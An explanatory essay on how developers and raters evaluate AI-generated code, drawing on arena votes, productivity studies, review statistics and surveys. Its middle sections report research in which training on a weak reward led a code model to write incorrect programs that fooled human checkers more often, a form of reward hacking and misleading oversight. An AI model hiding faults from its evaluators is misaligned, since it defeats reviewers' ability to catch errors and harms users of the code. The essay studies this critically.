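Votes on coding questions suggest that programmers don't simply like longer answers. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) analysed 500 Chatbot Arena votes about code. They used a model to label how the two answers in each pair differed, for instance in explanation length, and a regression to estimate which differences predicted the vote. People preferred shorter explanations of code, but AI systems judging the same pairs preferred longer ones.

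These votes came from the same site where longer answers usually won. Both findings can be true, because an answer may be long mainly because of its code, and voters may want different things from an essay than from a bug fix. However, a model assigned the labels, so they may contain mistakes. Votes also reflect personal taste. In a sample of 30 coding chats, the majority choice of a group of annotators matched the original voter's only 70% of the time.

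Correctness influences people's choices. *SWE-IF* (2025) compared 31 models and found that a combined score for working code and following instructions predicted human preference much better than either score alone. In *WebCraftBench* (2026), human votes on pairs of web applications agreed with automated test scores for 168 of 197 pairs. Among the 50 pairs with the largest gaps in score, the votes and scores disagreed only once, when the rater chose a polished application that crashed during its main function over a plainer one that worked.

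So raters can choose polish over function, but they seldom did so here when the difference in quality was large. Other annotators had reviewed and corrected the votes, which probably removed some hasty ones, so ordinary voters may be easier to sway. The raters had also seen the finished applications, and a crash is much easier to notice in use than in the code.

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site that runs code from two models and lets people try the results, edit the code and run it again before they vote. In one example, two programs for a photo gallery both look reasonable as code, but only one produces a good page. The researchers collected 4,731 votes from conversations in which code had run. Most AI judges predicted these votes better when they saw the results as well as the code.

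### Preferences and results

A preferred assistant isn't necessarily one that helps people work faster. Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, gave 243 people, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete short coding tasks. Some worked alone. The others had either code suggestions in the editor or a chat window, powered by one of seven models. The researchers compared how fast people worked with how often they used the model's output:

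| Model family | Time per task compared with no assistant | Editor suggestions accepted | Chat replies from which people copied code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama-34b | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 35% |

CodeLlama-34b saved programmers about a minute per task, yet they accepted fewer suggestions from it than from the smaller CodeLlama model, which saved no time. They also rated it the least helpful of the three models. Some complained that its suggestions ignored the surrounding code or used the wrong programming language. Its chat replies took about 10 seconds, twice as long as the other models' replies, and these programmers did not take the wait as a sign of quality.

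Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences do not correlate with performance. That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few models, especially since GPT-3.5 came first on both. The gap in accepted suggestions between the two CodeLlama models could also be due to chance (p = 0.19). The difference in speed is better supported. With chat, people using the larger model finished tasks about 23% faster than those using the smaller one (95% interval 3% to 39%).

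Participants with a chat window asked for more code and less prose. One wanted the assistant to "get rid of all explanations and stick to code only", unless the user asked for more. This fits the votes that Mittal and colleagues analysed. Programmers who read less prose have less chance to be persuaded by it, but they may also miss a warning that the code needs changes.

In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected votes from programmers doing their own work. Their code editor extension showed two suggestions, and the programmer accepted one with a keystroke or kept typing. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models, typically after 7 seconds. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, but at most 0.1 with rankings from most of the fixed sets of test problems.

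Chi and colleagues attribute the low correlations to differences between real work and test problems, which are often competition exercises. But people voting after 7 seconds can't check much, so some of the disagreement may come from votes for code that looked right. Correlations based on ten models or fewer are also very uncertain. The ranking is based on which suggestions people wanted to insert and doesn't account for whether that code later worked.

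### How training turns choices into rewards

Developers can use such choices to change a chatbot's behavior, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters first compare pairs of answers to the same question. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices, often with the same kind of formula that voting sites use:

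chance that raters prefer A = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If raters choose A three times out of four, the reward model should score it about 1.1 higher than B. The chatbot then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the chatbot more likely to write the kinds of answers that score high. Human raters don't see most of these answers, because having them judge every one would cost too much.

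An error that raters miss does not lower an answer's score. Suppose raters compare the faulty averaging function from the online shop example with a correct version that handles empty lists. Raters who notice the fault choose the correct version, but suppose 70% of those who miss it choose the faulty version because its explanation is simpler. If 40% of raters miss the fault, the faulty answer gets 28% of the votes and training discourages it. If 80% miss it, the faulty answer gets 56% and training encourages it.

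Training can favor answers with hidden faults even when most raters are careful. When a problem is too hard for the chatbot, all of its attempts may be wrong. Raters will then give the highest scores to the attempts whose faults they seldom notice, and the chatbot will produce more answers like them.

Raters' tastes can also affect style. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment by Singhal and colleagues, who trained a model using a reward model that had learned from Stack Exchange upvotes. The trained model wrote long answers of lower quality. The findings of Mittal and colleagues suggest that training with AI judges instead of people would favor longer explanations than programmers want.

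Wen and colleagues also cite the Purdue study as evidence that people approve flawed answers because the answers are verbose, but the study cannot establish this.

### Wen and colleagues' programming experiment

Wen and colleagues tested whether training could make incorrect programs harder to catch. They trained a small model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, to solve difficult algorithm problems in Python. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and the researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all of them.

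The researchers didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated the raters. In a pilot study, people typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts (r = 0.59) almost as well as the raters' verdicts correlated with each other (r = 0.63), and better than true correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts (r = 0.49).

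Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs from before and after this training. They had 10 minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and did not know which version of the model had written it. They earned up to $9 for a correct verdict. The researchers used 250 problems and reported these results:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
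| Incorrect programs that students judged correct | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Wrong verdicts on all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After the model was trained, the share of its programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly changed. The students put in slightly more effort than before, spending 558 seconds on each program compared with 540 and writing slightly more tests.

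Incorrect programs from before the training typically failed the first test a student wrote. After it, some incorrect programs passed three to five of the students' tests while failing most of the full set. One program passed all four of a student's tests, and the student was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set.

The later programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. These programs were harder to follow, with more complicated logic and fewer functions, so the students relied more on their own tests.

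These programs were almost the opposite of articulate wrong answers, because they had no friendly explanation and became less readable. The experiment therefore supports the idea that training can hide faults from raters, but it does not show whether polite or confident prose does so.

### Objections and a partial replication

Only ten students rated the answers. Nine made more mistakes after the training, but the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The students also judged difficult puzzles under a time limit, whereas a working programmer can take longer and often knows what the program is for.

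The reward is a bigger limitation because no person's choices went into training the programming model. The experiment is therefore as much a warning about using too few tests as about human feedback. A reward model based on real comparisons might have reflected other features of the code, including that it was hard to read.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found another problem in the code used by Wen and colleagues. The training program cut off each problem description after 384 tokens, which removed part of the text in about 30% of cases, and limited the model's programs to the same length. The model sometimes had to solve a problem without the full description. The limit on its programs may have encouraged dense code, which could explain some of the loss of readability. Wen and colleagues' paper did not mention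 the cuts.

Chandna and colleagues repeated part of an experiment in which a model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. It came from the same paper as the programming experiment, which they did not repeat. In the original set-up, the training program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model didn't receive the stories at all. Accuracy did not improve during training, although the reward rose. With full stories, a newer model and a few other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

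Several things changed at once, so the missing text may not explain everything. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near the level of guessing and no longer fell as the reward rose. They also did not repeat the tests with human raters. Wen and colleagues replied that missing information is realistic in human evaluation because raters often can't read everything. That is a fair reason to limit what raters see, but a much weaker reason to hide the question from the model.

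The story experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result is stronger evidence because most of the problem descriptions were complete, but nobody seems to have replicated it. I think the mechanism is plausible, but the effect would probably be smaller than reported in a well-run training program.

### Training on tests instead

Developers can also reward a model for code that passes tests, without asking raters. For comparison, Wen and colleagues rewarded a program only if it passed every test for its problem. Correctness improved, and the students approved incorrect programs far less often than after training on the two easiest tests. The students also became more confident in their verdicts, and their confidence was better justified.

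The model can no longer earn reward for code that fails only on inputs raters forget to check. But a test covers only what its writer thought of. If the only test with an empty list checked just that the averaging function didn't crash, training would reward the incorrect fix that returns 0.

Tests of code don't check the prose around it either. A chatbot could write a correct function, wrongly explain why it works or claim that it handles inputs it doesn't, and still get the full reward. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers in their story experiment, the model's explanations generally did not become convincing, and raters often said they were unsure. Test-based training may therefore make code more reliable without improving its explanations, so programmers who have good reason to trust the code may still have little reason to trust the explanation.

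Tests reward secure code only if at least one of them checks for security. If the tests searched only for ordinary names, the insecure and secure versions of the shop's search page would earn the same reward. A test that enters a quotation mark and a database command would reward only the secure version, but developers would need similar tests for every other kind of attack they wanted the model to prevent.

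## Who catches the errors

The compiler or the first run usually exposes an error that stops a program from running. An error that leaves the program working can pass every later check unless somebody suspects it, and experienced professionals miss many of these. People are also reviewing less code. At one company that researchers followed until April 2026, about a third of proposed code changes received no human review.

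A chatbot's incorrect answer may meet up to seven checks before and after it becomes part of released software:

| Check | Tends to catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The person who asked | Code that plainly fails, claims that contradict what they know | Errors in unfamiliar topics, flaws with no visible effect |
| Compiler | Bad syntax, missing functions | Wrong logic |
| Tests | Wrong results on the inputs tested | Inputs nobody thought of, misread requirements |
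| Security scanner | Known dangerous patterns | Rules specific to one program, such as who may edit what |
| A colleague | Misread requirements, odd design | Subtle errors in large changes |
| AI reviewer | Many ordinary bugs | Missing safeguards, requirements it hasn't seen |
| Users | Crashes, visibly wrong results | Security flaws, until somebody attacks |

Several weak checks in a row usually catch fewer errors than their individual catch rates suggest. If each of three checks catches half of the errors that reach it, only 12 or 13 of 100 errors should get through. But this assumes that errors that survive one check are no harder for the next to catch, which is seldom true. Suppose 50 of the errors are obvious and each check catches 80% of those that reach it, while the other 50 are subtle and each check catches only 20%. The first check still catches half of the 100, but the second catches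 only 16 of the remaining 50, because most of the obvious errors are gone, and the third catches 8 of 34. That leaves 26 errors, nearly all of them subtle. A fourth check of the same sort would catch few of these, so it could help much more to add one that looks for something different.

### What the person who asked needs to know

Three kinds of knowledge could help the person who asked spot errors. General programming experience teaches people where programs tend to break. Someone familiar with the particular language or library may know that a recommended function no longer exists. Security training teaches people to consider what an attacker would type. Someone who has spent 20 years on game graphics might see nothing odd in the online shop's vulnerable search page, while a recent graduate with one security course might recognize the flaw immediately.

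No published study seems to have compared the three directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Two Stanford participants with more than 40 years of programming experience submitted code with security flaws, so general experience doesn't guarantee that a programmer will catch errors. But *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe for the view that the ability to evaluate, debug and check AI output remains concentrated among experienced developers.

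Experienced developers are less likely than beginners to rate AI's solutions above their own. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, asked nearly 29,000 developers to compare the two. According to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), 60% of those with one or two years of experience rated the AI's solutions as better, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. Both groups may be right, because a beginner's own code is easier to improve on. The survey therefore measures deference to AI but provides very little evidence about who notices its mistakes.

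The evidence on the other two kinds of knowledge is weaker still. Familiarity with a topic made no significant difference in the small Purdue study. In the Stanford study, people with security experience copied clearly less from Codex on only two of the five tasks, and copying less doesn't necessarily mean they spotted errors.

Knowing about the specific flaw probably matters more than any general measure, such as years of experience. All 44 professionals in the Copilot experiment by Mousavi and colleagues left out the same check of a server's identity. More programming experience would not have helped them unless they had learned to make that check.

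People can also make up for missing knowledge by checking other sources, and the order in which they check them may matter. In a Stack Overflow pulse survey (2026), experienced developers still went to technical documentation first, while AI could be the first step for those in early or mid-career. Only 1% of respondents used AI alone. Developers who read the documentation first have an idea of what the code should look like before they see a chatbot's answer, while those who start with the chatbot need a reason to check the documentation, such as doubt about the answer.

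### Learning with an assistant

Programmers acquire much of this knowledge by making mistakes and fixing them, and an assistant can remove that practice. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Anthropic in which 52 mostly junior software engineers worked on tasks with Trio, a Python library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant for the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The assistant group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on the debugging questions. The assistant group was about two minutes faster on the tasks on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

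The debugging result matters most here because a person given a wrong answer must find the fault in unfamiliar code. The engineers without AI had run into more errors during the task and had to resolve them. Among those with AI, people who asked the assistant conceptual questions or had it explain its code generally scored better than those who only had it write the code. But participants chose these approaches themselves, so the stronger learners may have been the ones who asked. The quiz also came straight after a short task, so it doesn't show how the two groups would have compared after a month of using the library at work.

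Other learning experiments have had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that they have repeatedly found that AI can raise immediate performance while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, and that results vary widely with the design of the interaction. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments that can measure learning involve few people, and companies' usage records, which cover huge numbers of people, show only what they produced.

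Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI help would produce: more solutions accepted at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. The results fit the idea that contests which forbid AI admit people who use it alongside their own practice and exclude those who use it in place of practice. A talented programmer's record could show some of the same signs, so the pattern is uncertain evidence of AI use by any one person. Still, programmers practise finding faults through the quick retries that disappear from such records.

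### Compilers and tests

A compiler rejects a program that breaks the language's rules, so it would catch the few code errors in the Purdue study that involved syntax. A C++ compiler also rejects a call to a function that doesn't exist, but Python normally reports the problem only when it reaches that line. If that line handles refunds, a shop's program may run without error until the first customer asks for one.

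Code with wrong logic, the largest group in that study, mostly compiles, as the C++ beginner's program did.

Researchers at Queen's University in Canada examined 82,845 conversations between developers and ChatGPT, which contained 368,506 pieces of code. Much of that code had basic errors, according to LeadDev. ChatGPT's replies averaged about 2,000 characters, compared with 836 for a typical Stack Overflow answer. Nearly seven in ten conversations involved some back and forth, but often because users changed their goals or had to supply missing details, so the number of follow-up messages is a poor measure of how many errors users caught.

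Models can now deal with many of these errors before anyone sees them. *What's Wrong with Your Code Generated by Large Language Models?* (2024) describes one method, in which a model is given the original problem, its own faulty code, a list of bug categories and any error messages from failed runs. The model must then work out the cause, locate the bug and rewrite the code. An error message is a good clue, but when code runs and gives the wrong result, the model has to find the fault without one. If it misread the problem the first time, it may well do so again.

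Tests can catch wrong logic, but only by comparing the result with what somebody expected. Suppose a shop owner asks a chatbot for code that gives free delivery on orders over 50 euros. The chatbot writes code that also includes orders of exactly 50 euros, and a test that checks that a 50-euro order ships free. The test passes because it contains the same misreading as the code. The owner could have caught the error by working out a few delivery charges by hand from the shop's price list.

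Even independent tests can be too few. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, one student's four tests all passed on a badly faulty program. An AI system can easily produce a hundred more, but they add little if they all use ordinary inputs.

### Security scanners

A scanner can find the flaw in the search page without test input. It marks customer input as untrusted, follows it through the program and reports a flaw if it becomes part of a database command. If the program uses a prepared statement, the input never becomes part of the command, so the scanner reports nothing. This works because joining customer input to a command is dangerous in almost any program.

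Other flaws depend on what a particular program should allow. The code that let users edit each other's profiles in the study by Bappy and colleagues might look like an ordinary database update to a scanner with general rules, because nothing in the code specifies that users should be able to change only their own profiles.

Scanners also miss flaws they are supposed to detect. CodeQL, for example, missed every vulnerability in the sample programs from Asare and colleagues' Copilot study. Scanners raise false alarms too, and a programmer who has dismissed 20 of them may dismiss the next warning without reading it. A clean report therefore gives some reassurance about the patterns the scanner checks for, but very little about the rest of the program.

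### Review by colleagues

In many companies, a programmer submits work as a pull request, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can review before it joins the shared code. A colleague who knows the product may notice that free delivery starts at the wrong amount even though all the tests pass. Review takes time, and AI has made writing code much quicker than reviewing it.

A study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their output within a year. The company roughly reached that target, measured in pull requests per developer. By the end, it attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI in its own labels. The total number of pull requests was 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown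 only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the number of pull requests grew so much. If they cover the same period as the growth figure, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 39 received a written human comment and 11 had no human review. For each of those 100, there were about 3.1 in April 2026, or 310 in total, of which about 65 received a written human comment and 99 had no human review. Reviewers therefore wrote comments on more pull requests, while the number with no human review grew ninefold.

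The median reviewer approved about twice as many changes a month without comment as before, while the number of reviews with comments stayed at about three. An approval without a comment doesn't prove carelessness, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing to say. But it seems unlikely that the quality of the code improved just enough to explain the increase.

When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have taken them seriously. Pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end of the process. They didn't need more rounds of revision. He and colleagues interpret this as more engagement by reviewers and no extra rework by authors, although the AI-written changes may also have been more complex in ways the comparison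 couldn't adjust for.

The researchers could not count the errors that reviewers missed, so they looked for later signs of trouble. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same project. Over the whole period, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times and features 2.1 times, but the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

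This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence about subtle errors, because nobody undoes or repairs a change until they know something is wrong with it. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. A company with older code might have seen less growth in output, and so less pressure on its reviewers.

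Measured detection rates for this kind of review are hard to find. The closest come from the ten students in Wen and colleagues' study, who accepted 30% of the model's incorrect programs before its training and 48% afterwards. Professional reviewers know more than these students, but they often have to judge a larger change in a larger system, sometimes without running it.

### AI reviewers

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to point out problems in code that other models had written. The critic models found more bugs than human contractors paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critics' comments to the human ones in 63% of cases. That figure measures preference rather than detection, so a comment could win by describing the same bug more clearly.

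The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as "flawless". Most of that data was unrelated to code.

The models sometimes described bugs that did not exist, which could lead a person to "fix" correct code. Contractors paired with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. The contractors apparently helped mainly by rejecting false alarms. That requires enough time and knowledge to investigate each one, and a reviewer who approves most changes without comment may have neither.

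The models in that study are long out of date, and companies have adopted AI review faster than researchers have tested it. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI review covered more pull requests than human review within months of the 2025 announcement, and the company later approved some changes automatically. The researchers note that automated reviewers "are only beginning to be evaluated". According to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026), Uber's own figures put the share of its pull requests attributed to agents at more than 70% in August 2026. Uber also used agents for code review, though it still planned for people to approve some of the work.

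Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot, a more recent assistant, to review code. It nearly always corrected an old or unspecified protocol version, which was visible in the code. It often missed faults where a necessary step was missing, which are harder for people to notice too.

Having a different model review the code may help, since two models are less likely to make the same mistakes. But a reviewer that saw only the code and its passing test would not catch the free-delivery error. It would also need the owner's original request, and would have to read "over 50 euros" more carefully than the first model did.

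### After release

Users try far more inputs than any tester, so they are good at finding crashes and obviously wrong results. Customers will soon complain about an unexpected delivery charge, but fewer will report free delivery that they weren't entitled to, so that error may last until somebody checks the accounts.

Security flaws can last even longer because the program works for everyone who uses it as intended. The person most likely to find one is an attacker, who has no reason to report it. Sometimes an ordinary user reveals one by accident, as when a customer named O'Brien breaks the shop's search page by typing the apostrophe. A developer who understands the cause would switch to a prepared statement, but one who doesn't might ask a chatbot to stop the page from crashing and get code that displays "no results" whenever the database returns an error, which hides the flaw without fixing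 it.

### Why people who distrust AI accept its wrong answers

Stack Overflow's survey (2025) found that 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. Only 33% trusted it, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025). ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that developers commonly complained about output that looks plausible and compiles but wastes time.

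Stack Overflow (2026) collected 30,903 survey responses from 169 countries. According to Libnanews, almost half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and 6.6% said they would trust it for important decisions. These answers describe trust under particular conditions, so they don't show whether general distrust rose or fell after 2025. Prashanth Chandrasekar, the company's chief executive, told TechRadar that developers' skepticism "now acts as a critical safeguard" (*New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*).

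Distrust of AI-generated code is an unreliable safeguard if programmers don't always check the code. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work in the past year. @IT's Japanese report on the survey, *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026), states that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly and 61% said that it often looked right but was unreliable. Yet only 48% always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's recorded history), and 58% used AI for services their company could not do without.

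The gap between the 96% of developers who don't fully trust AI and the 48% who always check its answers looks worse than it is. The 96% can include someone who expects 99 of 100 answers to be right, and the 48% excludes someone who checks nine in ten. Sonar also benefits if companies worry about unchecked code. But even people with serious doubts about AI can sensibly accept most of its answers, and some of those will be wrong.

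Suppose a programmer believes that one chatbot answer in five is wrong, and quickly checks each answer by reading it and running the code once. Suppose 95% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones pass this check. Out of 1,000 answers, 760 correct ones and 120 wrong ones pass, so an answer that passes is about 86% likely to be correct. A programmer who distrusts chatbots in general can still accept all 880 answers and be right about most of them, but 120 errors end up in the code.

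A closer check that takes ten minutes and finds half of the remaining errors saves time on average only if a missed error would take more than about two and a half hours to deal with (10 / (0.136 × 0.5) ≈ 147 minutes). For a script that somebody will use once, the quick check is probably enough. The closer check is clearly worthwhile for the shop's search page, but customers would bear much of the harm from a data leak, and the programmer may not realize that the page needs more care than the script.

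Developers' condition for trusting AI, that its work be easy to verify, creates a similar problem. They will feel safest with code they can run immediately, and the vulnerable search page runs without trouble every time.

Cited sources could help programmers check answers better. @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026) reports that 78.7% of respondents to the 2026 Stack Overflow survey considered it important or very important for AI-generated code and technical answers to name their sources. A link to the official documentation could have led more of the Stanford participants to the warning about Codex's signing libraries, if they had opened it.

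Asking a colleague has the same weakness. The Decoder reports that in the 2025 survey, about three-quarters of developers said they would ask another person when they didn't trust an AI's answer. This helps with answers that look doubtful, but programmers have no such reason to ask about a wrong answer that reads well and runs.
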